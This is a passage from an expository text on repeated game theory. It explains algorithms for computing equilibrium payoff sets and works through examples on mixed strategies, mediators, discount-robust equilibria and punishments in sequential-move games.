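Firms could avoid these meetings by watching a random number that somebody else publishes, though they would still need a shared understanding of what each number means. Taking turns also requires a shared understanding, but no further contact. It may require more patience, however. In the dilemma where each player wanted 0.5, taking turns requires a δ of 3/4, compared with 1/2 when using a signal.

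## Computing every equilibrium payoff of a two-player game

Patient players can often do without a public signal, but the signal makes it much easier to calculate what players can achieve at a given δ. One has to calculate the worst punishments and the payoff set together, because the punishments determine which payoffs are possible and are themselves equilibria.

Ali's general method starts with the set E of all feasible payoffs and applies the operator repeatedly until nothing changes. Write mᵢ again for player i's lowest payoff in E. She obeys an action profile a only if her continuation payoff satisfies

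wᵢ ≥ mᵢ + (1−δ)/δ × [dᵢ(a) − uᵢ(a)].

The right-hand side is the continuation payoff that player i requires. With a signal, the next E consists of the totals (1−δ)u(a) + δw, for every w in E that meets both players' requirements, and all averages of these totals. If the lowest payoffs rise, the threats become milder and the next round may remove more payoffs.

Gan and Majumdar (2025) show in *Value-Set Iteration* that solving a very long game backwards from a fixed last period can miss equilibrium payoffs of the game without one. In their example, two players play a prisoner's dilemma that continues while both cooperate and ends once either defects. At a discount factor of 2/3, they can cooperate forever if there is no last period. If there is one, both defect in it, so both defect in the period before, and so on back to the start, however long the game is.

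Without a signal, E may break up into scattered points. In *Computing Equilibria in Discounted 2 x 2 Supergames*, Berg and Kitti (2013) therefore compute a graph of the equilibrium paths for two-player games with two actions per player. With a signal, E is convex in every round, so a computer can store it as a list of corners. The list can still become very long, because in each round every action profile may turn each corner of E into a new one. With nine action profiles, E could have as many as 9⁶, or 531,441, corners after five rounds.

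### At most three corners per action profile

Abreu and Sannikov avoid this growth by working out which continuation payoffs can produce a corner of the final set V.

Suppose first that u(a) itself meets both requirements, so that the incentive constraints are slack when the players repeat a. They can then play a forever, so u(a) is in V. The total payoff from any play that starts with a lies on the line segment between u(a) and the continuation payoff w, and w is also in V. A corner of V cannot lie between two other points of V, so the only corner that play starting with a can produce is u(a).

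Now suppose that u(a) falls short of at least one requirement, and let v be the total that a and w produce. If w were above both requirements, we could move it slightly towards v without violating either, and the total would move in the same direction, to a point z just beyond v. Then v would lie between w and z, which are both in V, so v would not be a corner. Therefore, at a corner, at least one player gets exactly the continuation payoff she requires, so her incentive constraint is binding.

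On a graph of w₁ and w₂, player 1's requirement binds along a vertical line and player 2's along a horizontal one. Each line crosses the boundary of V at most twice, so at most four continuation payoffs can produce corners.

In fact there are never more than three. If u(a) meets one player's requirement, the same argument shows that the other player's constraint must bind, which leaves at most two points. If u(a) meets neither requirement, suppose there were four different points, and let p be the lower of the two on the vertical line. The other point on that line is directly above p, and the points on the horizontal line are below p and to its right. The total that a produces from p is below p and to its left, because u(a) is. All these points are in V and they surround p, so p is inside V, which contradicts its being on the boundary.

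A game with nine action profiles therefore has at most 27 corners at any δ. According to Abreu and Sannikov, economists did not know before this result whether the number was finite.

Their algorithm applies the rule in every round. For each action profile a, it keeps u(a) if the constraints are slack, and otherwise keeps only the totals from continuation payoffs at which a constraint binds. The rule describes V, not the larger sets that come before it, so applying it to those sets could discard too much. To prevent this, Abreu and Sannikov start with the security levels as threats and never let a threat become harsher from one round to the next. They prove that each set then contains V and lies inside the set the full operator would produce. The full operator's sets shrink to V, so theirs do too.

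### A check by hand

The impatient prisoner's dilemma is small enough to work through by hand. Mutual cooperation gives payoffs of (1, 1), mutual defection gives (0, 0), and a player who defects alone gets 2 while the other gets −0.4. At δ = 0.3 with a signal, the payoff set should be the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1.6, 0) and (0, 1.6).

In the first round, the threats are the security levels of 0, and E is the set of all feasible payoffs:

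- **(C, C):** Each player requires a continuation payoff of 7/3. The two payoffs never add up to more than 2, so this profile drops out at once.
- **(D, D):** Nobody gains by deviating, so the constraints are slack and the profile produces (0, 0).
- **(D, C):** Player 1 requires 0 and player 2 requires about 0.933, but (2, −0.4) gives player 2 less than that. Three continuation payoffs make a constraint bind: (0, 0.933), (0, 1.714) and (1.048, 0.933). They produce the totals (1.4, 0), (1.4, 0.234) and (1.714, 0).
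- **(C, D):** The totals are the mirror images of those for (D, C).

All averages of these totals form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1.714, 0) and (0, 1.714). The full operator would also have used the continuation payoff (1, 1) after (D, C), where neither constraint binds, and kept (1.7, 0.02) as a corner.

From then on, every set is a triangle of the same shape. If its long side joins (x, 0) and (0, x), the next round replaces x with 1.12 + 0.3x:

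| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.7143 | 1.6343 | 1.6103 | 1.6031 | 1.6009 |

Each step multiplies the distance from 1.6 by 0.3. Once this pattern is clear, we can stop iterating and solve x = 1.12 + 0.3x, which gives x = 1.6. The final set has three corners, although the bound allows up to twelve.

### Two firms and a speed test

Abreu and Sannikov illustrate the algorithm with their duopoly of unequal firms:

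| | Firm 2: L | Firm 2: M | Firm 2: H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: L** | 16, 9 | 3, 13 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm 1: M** | 21, 1 | 10, 4 | −1, 0 |
| **Firm 1: H** | 9, 0 | 5, −4 | −5, −15 |

The payoff set has six corners at both δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.4, but the firms reach them differently. Firm 2 gains 4 by deviating from (L, L), and its worst payoff is 0, so at δ = 0.4 it needs a continuation payoff of at least 6 to stay at (L, L). It gets 9 from (L, L), and firm 1's constraint is slack too, so the firms can repeat (L, L) forever and (16, 9) is a corner.

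At δ = 0.3 firm 2 requires 4 × 7/3, or about 9.33, which is slightly more than (L, L) pays. The firms have to favour it from time to time. To reach the corner that starts with (L, L), they use the signal after each period to choose the next outputs, with these probabilities:

| Outputs today | (L, L) next | (L, M) next | (M, L) next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (L, L) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
| (L, M) | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |
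| (M, L) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

The probabilities follow from the binding constraints. After (L, M), for example, firm 1 needs compensation for holding back its output, so the firms sometimes play (M, L), firm 1's most profitable outcome. The algorithm took 23 rounds and 0.11 seconds to solve this case.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, the corners and binding constraints give equations that one can often solve exactly. At δ = 0.4, firm 1's worst payoff is (3,573 − √12,520,729)/80, or about 0.43. An economist can use such a formula to see how a small change in costs or demand would affect the worst punishment, without running the algorithm again.

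An earlier method, from Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin's *Computing Supergame Equilibria* (2003), encloses the payoff set with straight lines instead of listing its corners. It uses a fixed number of directions. For each direction and action profile, the computer finds the total that lies furthest in that direction while meeting both players' requirements. This is a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. The lines through the furthest totals enclose a set that contains V.

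Abreu and Sannikov compared the two methods on a Cournot duopoly in which each firm chooses among 15 outputs, giving 225 action profiles, at δ = 0.8. With the same error threshold of 0.0001, the linear programs took 48 rounds and 6 minutes 51 seconds, and their own algorithm took 8 rounds and 0.34 seconds. The two implementations were written in different languages, so the ratio of about 1,200 to 1 is only a rough guide. There is still reason to expect a large difference, because with M profiles and L directions, the linear-programming method needs at least on the order of ML² steps per round, against M log M for Abreu and Sannikov's algorithm. The test used 72 directions, and they estimate that an accuracy of 0.00001 would require at least 1,000 directions.

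### Checking the answer from inside

Both methods approach V from outside, so if they stop early, the result may include payoffs that no equilibrium gives. Judd and colleagues therefore also construct a set inside V. They shrink the outer set by 2 or 3% and check whether the smaller set is self-generating. If it is, all its payoffs are equilibrium payoffs, and V lies between two nearly identical sets.

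The check can fail even when the outer set is accurate. Abreu and Sannikov give a game in which V at δ = 0.6 is a thin triangle with corners (0, 0), (490, 440) and (440, 490). Shrinking it by 2% moves the corner at (0, 0) to (6.2, 6.2). This makes the worst punishment milder, so the players require higher continuation payoffs. Supporting the most unequal payoffs in the smaller triangle then requires continuation payoffs outside it.

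Their remedy is to keep applying the operator to the smaller set. If the resulting sets together contain the smaller set, they all consist of equilibrium payoffs. In the thin triangle, this check succeeds after 31 rounds, in less than a tenth of a second.

### Games in which the state changes

In a stochastic game, payoffs depend on a state, such as the firms' capacities, which can change between periods and which the players' actions may influence. The calculation needs a payoff set for each state. *Computing Equilibria of Dynamic Games* extends the inner and outer approximations to such games, and Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov's (2020) *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring* extends the distinction between slack and binding constraints. When the constraints are slack, the players can continue with the same plan, so their algorithm solves for that plan's payoffs in all states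 together. When a constraint binds, the algorithm takes the continuation payoff from its current estimate of the payoff sets.

The *Supplement to "Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring"* (2020), by the same three economists, includes a prisoner's dilemma with a poor state and a rich one, at δ = 2/3. In the poor state, mutual cooperation pays 1 each and mutual defection pays 0. A player who defects alone gets 2 and the other gets −1. In the rich state, every payoff is 2 higher. The players stay in the current state with probability 1/3 if they choose the same action and 1/2 if they don't.

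Permanent defection is the worst punishment, worth 8/11 from the poor state and 14/11 from the rich one. Permanent cooperation is worth 1 more in each state. If the players want to favour player 1 a little, they should let her defect alone in the rich state. The immediate payoffs change by the same amounts in both states, but the current state is more likely to last when the players' actions differ, which hurts them only in the poor state. The algorithm computed the sets of equilibrium payoffs in 0.37 seconds, and the set has six corners for the poor state and four for the rich one.

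A second example concerns three people with fluctuating incomes who help each other voluntarily. If two of them can sign a binding contract to share everything they have, the contract protects them even if the third stops helping, so their worst joint payoff rises from about 0.805 to 1.04. They then have less to lose by refusing to help the third person. In this example, this weaker incentive outweighs the benefit of the contract, and the best outcomes the group can sustain become worse.

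### Three players and infinitely many corners

The bound of three corners per action profile depends on the game having two players. A binding constraint is then a line, which crosses the boundary of a convex set at most twice. With three players it is a plane, and the polygon where a plane cuts a convex solid can have any number of corners.

The supplement gives a three-player repeated game at δ = 1/2 in which the number is infinite. Equilibrium play can involve only four action profiles. One is a Nash equilibrium with payoffs (4, 4, 4), and the other three give 8 to two players and 0 to the third. The player who gets 0 could get 3 by deviating, while the other two are already playing best replies.

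Player 3's worst payoff is 3. To accept 0 today, she needs a continuation payoff of 6, which brings her average to 3. When she is being punished, the continuation payoffs that produce corners are therefore points where an edge of V crosses the plane w₃ = 6.

One corner of V is (5.5, 7.5, 3), so by symmetry (3, 5.5, 7.5) is also a corner. The edge from (3, 5.5, 7.5) to (4, 4, 4) crosses the plane where player 3 gets 6, and the crossing point produces a new corner at about (5.71, 6.43, 3). Rearranging the new corner's payoffs gives another point where player 3 gets more than 6. The edge from that point to (4, 4, 4) produces a further corner, and so on without end. The corners accumulate at ((9+√5)/2, (11+√5)/2, 3), or about (5.62, 6.62, 3), which the same steps map to itself, and at its rearrangements.

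No computer can list all these corners, but a computer can still approximate the set. Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov use directions for three-player games, as Judd and colleagues do, but their algorithm adds useful directions and drops redundant ones. In one test, three players decide whether to contribute to a common project. Each contribution gives everyone 2 and costs the contributor 3. At δ = 2/3, the new algorithm took about 3 seconds, while their version of the older method took 3 minutes 38 seconds.

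The calculation is much easier if players can pay each other. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*, show that the highest joint payoff and each player's worst payoff, n + 1 numbers per state, then describe the whole payoff set. Players can use initial payments to divide the joint payoff in any way that gives each at least her worst payoff, and they can destroy money to reach lower totals.

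Payments during the game also help with incentives, as they did in the three-output duopoly. In one of Goldlücke and Kranz's examples, mutual cooperation pays (4, 2) and mutual defection pays (0, 1). Player 1 gains 1 by defecting and player 2 gains 4. Without payments, player 1 cooperates only if δ is at least 0.2, and player 2 only if it is at least 0.8. If player 1 can pay player 2 to cooperate, only the players' total gain from defecting and total loss from permanent defection matter. Both totals are 5, so a δ of 1/2 is enough.

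### When players see only noisy evidence

Most of these algorithms assume that players observe each other's actions. Goldlücke and Kranz also allow noisy evidence, but only where players can pay each other. Karabegovic (2024), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*, computes payoff sets for players who make no payments and see only a public outcome that depends on both their actions and chance. They can also use a separate signal to coordinate. Each outcome needs its own continuation payoffs, which a player weights by the outcome's probability.

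Her first example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. If the players observed actions exactly, they could cooperate whenever δ is at least 1/3. Instead, they see only a good or a bad outcome. The good outcome has probability 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/2 if one does and 1/4 if neither does.

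A player who defects from mutual cooperation gains 1 today but reduces the chance of the good outcome by 1/6. Deterring her requires a continuation payoff that is 6(1−δ)/δ higher after the good outcome than after the bad one. This gap is 2/3 at δ = 0.9 and 1.5 at δ = 0.8. Even when nobody defects, the bad outcome occurs a third of the time, and the players then receive the lower continuation payoff. Karabegovic finds that permanent defection is the only equilibrium at δ = 0.8 or below, but that there are others at δ = 0.9.

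She also solves Abreu and Sannikov's duopoly with four possible outcomes, where a firm that raises its output from L to M has a 50% chance of going undetected. At δ = 1/2 or below, the firms can only repeat the one-period equilibrium. At δ = 0.9, they can reach almost every feasible payoff above their security levels.

With noisy evidence, the number of corners again grows exponentially. In the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.9, Karabegovic's program needed about 64 hours for 17 rounds. Dropping corners that barely affect the shape cut this to about 10 minutes. But removing corners makes a convex set slightly smaller, so the faster version may miss some equilibrium payoffs. The program handles up to three actions per player and four outcomes.

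Gan and Majumdar study how hard such calculations are in general. Their method covers stochastic games with any number of players and a mediator who gives private recommendations, and it finds nearly optimal equilibria if players tolerate a small incentive to deviate. For a fixed number of players and a fixed accuracy, the running time grows as a power of the size of the payoff tables, but it rises exponentially with the number of players. They prove that some approximation is unavoidable. An exactly optimal plan may require irrational numbers, and if players tolerate no incentive to deviate, even getting within a constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

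## Mixed actions and private recommendations: what a public signal cannot do

Every player can learn from a public signal what the others are about to do. This helps them coordinate, but it also lets a punished player choose her best reply and a player who is supposed to cooperate see exactly when she could exploit her partner. Players can keep each other uncertain by randomising privately, or by following a mediator who tells each player only her own recommended action.

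### Lower payoffs through mixing

In Fudenberg and Maskin's common-payoff game, three players each get 1 if their choices all match and 0 otherwise. With pure actions, every equilibrium gives each of them 1, because two of the three always choose the same action and the third can match them. A public signal does not change this, since after any draw the players still know which action profile to play.

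This argument fails when players randomise privately, because nobody knows for certain which action to match. The lowest equilibrium payoff w falls to 1/4, which each player gets if all three toss fair coins. It cannot be lower because, whatever probabilities the players use, at least two of them choose the same action with probability 1/2 or more each. The third can choose that action too and get at least 1/4 today, so w ≥ (1−δ)/4 + δw, which means w ≥ 1/4.

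The lower floor also changes which pure paths the players can follow. Without mixing, no equilibrium path contains a period of mismatched actions. With mixing, some do. Suppose two players choose A and the third B for one period, and all three choose A from then on. Each player's payoff from this path is δ. The third player could get 1 today by choosing A, but if all three then toss coins forever, she gets only 1/4 afterwards. She therefore chooses B if δ ≥ (1−δ) + δ/4, or δ ≥ 4/7.

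If the players discount at all, their equilibrium payoff cannot fall below 1/4, however patient they are. Without discounting, the older folk theorem of Aumann and Shapley and of Rubinstein applies, so the payoff can be anything above 0. Fudenberg and Maskin use the game to show that the equilibrium set can jump when δ reaches 1.

A mediator who sends secret recommendations cannot lower the floor of 1/4 either. Let w be the payoff in the worst equilibrium, and suppose that today's recommendations in that equilibrium all match with probability p, and that player i is the odd one out with probability qᵢ. These four probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. Each player gets p today by obeying, while player i could get qᵢ today by doing the opposite of what she is told. Either way, she gets at least w later, so w is at least as large as each of the four probabilities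 and therefore at least 1/4.

In other games, two players who coordinate secretly can hurt a third more than by mixing independently. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails, while player 3 bets on two heads, two tails or a mismatch and gets 1 if she is right and 0 otherwise. If a public draw determines the choices, she sees it and always wins. If players 1 and 2 randomise independently, they do best by each choosing heads with probability 2/3, which gives her 4/9 on average. If they coordinate secretly and make the three outcomes equally likely, she gets only 1/3 on average. Fudenberg and Maskin mention punishments of this kind but, following the literature on repeated games, rule them out.

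### Keeping a punisher indifferent

Coin tossing in the common-payoff game needs no policing, because it is already an equilibrium of the stage game. Punishers often have to mix between actions that pay them different amounts today, as in this example from *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
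| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 2's best action is always R, so the one-period equilibrium is (B, R), which gives each player a payoff of 1. Player 1's security level in pure actions is also 1. A public draw between L and R would not lower it, because player 1 would see the result and play T against L and B against R. But if player 2 chooses between L and R with a private coin toss, player 1 gets only 1/2 on average from either action.

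Player 2 would rather play R than toss the coin, because when player 1 chooses B, R earns her 1 and L earns her 0. The players can punish her for playing M, which the coin never selects, but to keep her indifferent between L and R, they have to reward her later for playing L by exactly as much as she loses by playing it today.

At δ = 0.9, the players can do this with a public signal. In each period of the punishment, player 1 plays B and player 2 tosses her coin. If she plays R, the punishment continues. If she plays L, a public draw ends it with probability 1/9. After that, the players use a public draw in every period to choose (T, R) with probability 2/3 and (B, M) with probability 1/3, which gives average payoffs of (1, 2). If player 1 deviates at any point, the punishment restarts. If player 2 visibly deviates, the players play (B, R) forever.

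While the punishment lasts, player 2's average payoff is 1, and it would rise to 2 once the punishment ended. Choosing R gains her 0.1 in weighted payoff today, and choosing L gains her 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 in expected future payoff, so she is indifferent and willing to let the coin decide. The punishment gives player 1 an average payoff of 2/3, below the 1 that she can guarantee herself against pure actions. Switching to T would earn her the same 1/2 today, but it would restart the punishment and reduce her average payoff to 0.65.

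Fudenberg and Maskin use a similar method in two-player games. A punisher who draws an action that lowers her current payoff is rewarded with a small chance that both players will stop punishing each other and move to a one-period equilibrium. If the players could inspect each other's randomising devices afterwards, they would not need these rewards, because they could punish a player for not playing the action her device selected.

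In Abreu's penal codes, each player has a single punishment path, which play leaves only after a deviation. A mixed punishment needs more than one path even when everybody obeys, because L and R must lead to different futures. Berg and Schoenmakers construct equilibria in which the players use different mixed actions after each action profile. They find that players then need much less patience to achieve some payoffs than they would with pure strategies.

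### Recommendations that only one player hears

Prokopovych and Smith study a mediator who picks an action profile at random in every period and tells each player only her own action. The players all know the probabilities, which can depend on past actions. Past recommendations stay secret, and players do not base their choices on the ones they received earlier. Self-generation still works, except that obeying the mediator in each period must now be an equilibrium of the one-period game whose payoffs include the continuation payoffs.

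Secrecy helps even in a two-period game. In Prokopovych and Smith's version of Chicken, each player gets 8 if both choose Y and 0 if both choose X. If only one chooses X, that player gets 10 and the other gets 2. The players want to choose (Y, Y) in the first period. Either could gain 2 in that period by switching to X, and the worst second-period equilibrium for her gives her 2. So each must expect at least 2 + 2/δ in the second period if she chooses Y, or 6 when δ = 1/2.

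- **Without any device**, the second-period equilibria pay (10, 2), (2, 10) and (5, 5). None of them gives both players 6.
- **With a public coin toss** between (10, 2) and (2, 10), each expects 6. This is just enough at δ = 1/2 and too little at any lower δ.
- **With a mediator** who picks (Y, Y), (Y, X) and (X, Y) with equal probability, each expects 20/3. The players can then choose (Y, Y) in the first period whenever δ is at least 3/7.

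As in the earlier game of Chicken, a player who hears "Y" is willing to obey. Here she expects 5 whether she obeys or switches.

Recommendations are useless in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because defection is always better, but they can help when the game is repeated. In one example, a lone cooperator gets −0.4, a lone defector gets 2, and mutual cooperation pays 1 each. When δ is between 0.2 and 1/2, players who use a public signal and pure actions can get at most 1.6 in total, or 0.8 each if they split it equally.

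At δ = 0.49, suppose the mediator recommends (C, C) with probability 0.8, and (C, D) and (D, C) with probability 0.1 each. If both cooperate, the mediator does the same in the next period. If only one cooperates, she gets an average of 1.6 from then on and the other player gets 0. If both defect, they defect forever. A player who hears "C" infers that her partner also heard "C" with probability 8/9, and compares these average payoffs:

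| | Partner heard "C" | Partner heard "D" | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 0.968 | 0.58 | 0.925 |
| **She defects** | 1.02 | 0 | 0.907 |

A player who hears "C" obeys because she doesn't know whether her partner will cooperate. If she knew that her partner was about to cooperate, she would defect, which is why a public signal cannot sustain (C, C) at this δ. A player who hears "D" also obeys, since defecting gives her 1.02 and cooperating gives her 0.968. Before the recommendations, each player expects a payoff of about 0.934.

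As δ approaches 1/2, Prokopovych and Smith's mediator can recommend one-sided defection less often, and the players' payoffs approach 1. Less patient players need more uncertainty, so at δ = 0.3 the mediator can recommend (C, C) only occasionally, for instance with probability 0.1 and each of the other two profiles with probability 0.45. Each player's expected payoff is then about 0.814, still slightly more than 0.8.

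Independent mixing can create the same kind of uncertainty. At δ = 0.49, suppose each player cooperates with probability 0.92 and a public signal arranges the same rewards after each outcome as before. Each player then expects about 0.94. But the players sometimes both defect by chance, which ends cooperation for good. The mediator avoids this by never recommending (D, D). If it recommends (C, D) and (D, C) with probability 0.07 each, each player expects about 0.95.

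### When secrecy protects disobedience

Keeping recommendations private can also make a deviation impossible to detect. In Prokopovych and Smith's other prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator gets −1 instead of −0.4, and δ is 1/2. With a public signal, the players can reach every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least 0, a region of area 3/2, but they cannot reach all of it with private recommendations alone.

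The players can reach more payoffs than with independent mixing, which Sorin's analysis implies gives the unit square and two line segments. Suppose the mediator recommends (D, C) with probability 0.8 and (C, D) with probability 0.2. Both players then cooperate forever, unless they both defected in the first period, in which case they defect forever. The lone cooperator gets −1 in the first period and 1 afterwards, an average of 0, the same as from defecting. The lone defector averages 3/2. The expected payoffs are (1.2, 0.3), which lie outside the square and the segments.

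In this arrangement, each player can work out what the other heard, so the recommendation serves as a public draw. The mediator can produce the whole triangle with corners (0, 0), (3/2, 0) and (0, 3/2) by varying the probabilities and sometimes recommending (D, D). The triangle and the square together give an area of at least 5/4.

The mediator can produce the payoffs (1, 1) and (0, 3/2) but none strictly between them, so the set of equilibrium payoffs is not convex. To get (1/2, 5/4), for example, player 1 must always cooperate, while the mediator sometimes tells player 2 to cooperate and sometimes to defect. If player 2 hears "C" and defects, player 1 sees the same action as when player 2 obeys "D", so the players cannot punish her for disobeying "C" without also punishing her for obeying "D". Player 2 therefore prefers to defect every time, as she would if she had tossed a private coin.

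With a public coin toss, everyone knows afterwards what a player should have done. Prokopovych and Smith point out that a mediator could also make this known by announcing the recommended profile after the players have moved. The players would still be uncertain about each other's recommendations when they chose their actions, but afterwards they could recognise disobedience and decide how to continue based on the announcement.

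In the dilemma with a loss of 0.4, the mediator did not need to make an announcement. There too, a player who heard "C" and defected could pass for one who had heard "D", but she gained nothing by it because a lone defector got 0 from the next period on whichever she had heard. On the line between (1, 1) and (0, 3/2), however, player 2 must get at least 1 after defecting alone. Whether secrecy helps therefore depends on the payoff that a player who defects as instructed must get from the next period on.

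### Strategies that work at every high discount factor

A player will mix between actions with different payoffs today only if later rewards, discounted at δ, exactly offset the difference. In the mixed punishment above, the probability of 1/9 makes player 2 indifferent only at δ = 0.9. She would strictly prefer L at δ = 0.91 and R at δ = 0.89, so she would not mix at either value.

*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* examines what remains possible if the same strategies must form an equilibrium at every δ above some threshold. Players might want such strategies because they do not know how long their relationship will last or what future interest rates will be. A player may also represent a group, such as a political party, whose members differ in patience.

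The requirement rules out mixing between actions that pay different amounts today. Suppose a player mixes between two actions, and let g₀ be the difference in her payoff today, g₁ the expected difference tomorrow, and so on. She is indifferent at a given δ if

g₀ + δg₁ + δ²g₂ + … = 0.

For a single value of δ, the later terms can offset g₀. But if the equation holds throughout an interval, every coefficient, including g₀, must be zero, because a power series that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere.

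Under this test, players in a prisoner's dilemma can never mix, because defection always gives a higher payoff today. Sorin's equilibria with private randomisation therefore fail, while cooperation backed by the threat of permanent defection passes. Coin tossing in the common-payoff game also passes, because each player gets 1/4 from either action.

The requirement also limits how harshly the players can punish. In the game with actions L, M and R, player 2 can no longer mix between L and R, but she can mix between L and M, which both give her 0. If she chooses L with probability 3/4 and M with probability 1/4, player 1 gets 3/4 from either of player 1's actions. Player 1's floor is therefore 3/4 if the strategies must work at every high δ, compared with 1/2 with unrestricted mixing and 1 with pure actions. The earlier punishment, which held player 1 to 2/3, is too harsh to meet the requirement.

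A folk theorem still holds with these new floors if the set of payoffs above them has as many dimensions as there are players. The proof uses stick-and-carrot punishments and no public signal. During the stick phase, the punishers mix only between actions that give them the same payoff, so later play need not depend on which of these actions they draw. They still face punishment for any other action.

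Noisy evidence makes the requirement stricter. In one of the paper's examples, the players of a prisoner's dilemma see only a good or a bad outcome. The good outcome has probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. A defection is thus hard to detect unless the other player also defects. By defecting occasionally, each player makes her partner's defections easier to detect. As δ approaches 1, this raises the best equal payoff from 1 to about 1.04.

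Players who want strategies that work at every high δ have to give up this gain. Without a public signal, they can use only pure action profiles and one-period equilibria in almost all games with noisy public evidence. Two actions with the same payoff today usually lead to different outcomes, and the players' later responses to those outcomes would make one action better than the other.

A public signal can restore some of this mixing if each player's action produces its own separate evidence. The signal can also make a strategy profile work over a wider range of δ. Suppose the players use it to forget the past and start again with probability r after each period. Their incentives at δ then match the original incentives at δ(1−r). If the original strategies work for every δ between 0.55 and 0.65, restarting with probability 0.38 makes them work for every δ above about 0.89.

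If the players have only private evidence about each other's actions, and one player's evidence reveals nothing about the other's evidence once their actions are fixed, then the only robust outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection.

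## Games with moves in sequence: when the punishment must fit the crime

In the repeated games discussed so far, players move at the same time within each period, so nobody can respond to a deviation until the next period. When players move in turn, one of them may see a deviation and respond before the period ends. One punishment per player may then not be enough. Mailath and colleagues showed this with two examples in 2004, then revised and extended the work in *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (2017).

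### A punisher who needs a reward

Player I chooses L, R or R′. If he chooses R, player II sees this and replies with ℓ or r. After L or R′ she has no decision to make. The payoffs are:

| Choices | Player I | Player II |
|---|---|---|
| L | −1 | 10 |
| R, then ℓ | 5 | 5 |
| R, then r | 0 | 3 |
| R′ | 2 | 2 |

If they played this game only once, player II would answer R with ℓ, so player I would choose R. But suppose a second period follows, in which each player chooses A or B. They get 5 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 each if their choices differ. They see a public signal before this second choice, and each player's total payoff is the sum of that player's payoffs in the two periods.

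If player I chooses L, the players can promise him at most 5 in the second period, for a total of 4. If he chooses R and player II answers with ℓ, he gets 5 in the first period and at least 1 in the second, for a total of at least 6. Second-period punishment alone therefore cannot deter him from choosing R. To get him to choose L, player II has to answer R with r.

After R, player II gets 3 in the first period if she chooses r and 5 if she chooses ℓ. Let y be what each player gets in the second period after R and r. If she chooses ℓ, the players can punish her by both choosing B in the second period, which gives her 1. She therefore chooses r only if 3 + y ≥ 5 + 1, so y must be at least 3. But player I must still prefer L to R, which requires 0 + y ≤ 4. So y must lie between 3 and 4.

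After R′, player II cannot respond within the period, so only the second period can deter player I. He gets 2 in the first period, and he prefers L only if he then gets at most 2 in the second.

In a simple strategy profile, play after player I deviates doesn't depend on which deviation he chose, so the second-period payoff must be the same after R and r as after R′. This is impossible here, because the payoff must be at least 3 after R and r and at most 2 after R′. If it were 3 in both cases, player I would get 5 from R′. If it were 2, player II would get 5 from r and 6 from ℓ, so she would choose ℓ and leave R unpunished.

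The players can sustain L if they treat the two deviations differently:

| First period | Second-period payoff to each | Player I's total | Player II's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| R, then r | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| R, then ℓ | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| R′ | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Player I would like to reach the third row, but player II would rather choose r and get 6.5.

The same argument works when the players repeat a single game. Mailath and colleagues let each period begin with a simultaneous choice of A or B. If both choose A, the game with L, R and R′ follows. If both choose B, each gets 1, and if their choices differ, each gets 0. In the last period, players who both choose A go on to play R and ℓ and get 5 each, which reproduces the coordination game.

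### What the signal adds

The coordination game's two pure equilibria pay 5 and 1, both outside the range from 3 to 4. After R and r, a payoff of 5 would give player I a total of 5, more than he gets from L. A payoff of 1 would give player II a total of 4, less than she gets from ℓ. With the signal, the players can get an expected payoff of y by both choosing A with probability (y−1)/4 and both choosing B otherwise. Any probability between 1/2 and 3/4 gives a y between 3 and 4, and 5/8 gives the 3.5 in the table.

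Private randomisation cannot replace the public signal, because the coordination game's only mixed equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 5/6. A draw before the first period would not help either, because once the players had seen it, they would face a game without a signal, in which player I never chooses L. As in the impatient prisoner's dilemma, the draw has to come between the action and its reward. The players could produce it themselves with a jointly controlled lottery.

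A 2015 version of the article removes the need for the signal by adding a third equilibrium to the coordination game. The three equilibria pay each player 6, 4 and 2 respectively. L now gives player I a payoff of 0. R followed by ℓ pays each player 6, while R followed by r pays 1 to player I and 5 to player II. R′ pays each player 3. The players can sustain L by using the equilibrium that pays 4 after R and r, and the one that pays 2 after R′. No single equilibrium would work in both cases.

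With these numbers, however, a public signal would make a single punishment possible again. A draw that gives each player 3 on average just meets every condition, because player II gets 8 from either reply to R and player I gets 6 from either R′ or L. Without a signal, two punishments are needed here because of the gap between 2 and 4. In the 2004 example no signal can help, because the two conditions contradict each other whatever payoffs are available.

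### Why Abreu's argument breaks down

Abreu's proof replaces whatever follows a player's deviation with that player's worst equilibrium. In a simultaneous-move game, this can only make deviating less attractive. Here, replacing the 3.5 after R and r with 1 would make R less attractive to player I if player II still chose r. But player II would then get 4 from r and 6 from ℓ, so she would choose ℓ, and R would become profitable for player I.

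The difficulty disappears if we treat the two choices as simultaneous. Player II then picks a plan, "r if he chooses R", as player I moves. Since he chooses L, she never has to carry out the plan, so it doesn't lower her payoff. A single punishment worth 1 is then enough, because player I would get 1 from R and 3 from R′, compared with 4 from L.

Mailath and colleagues point out that this profile is subgame-perfect in the simultaneous version only because no subgame begins with player II's reply. If player I chose R, player II would not carry out her threat, so it is no more credible than Bob's threat to destroy the world in Ali's example.

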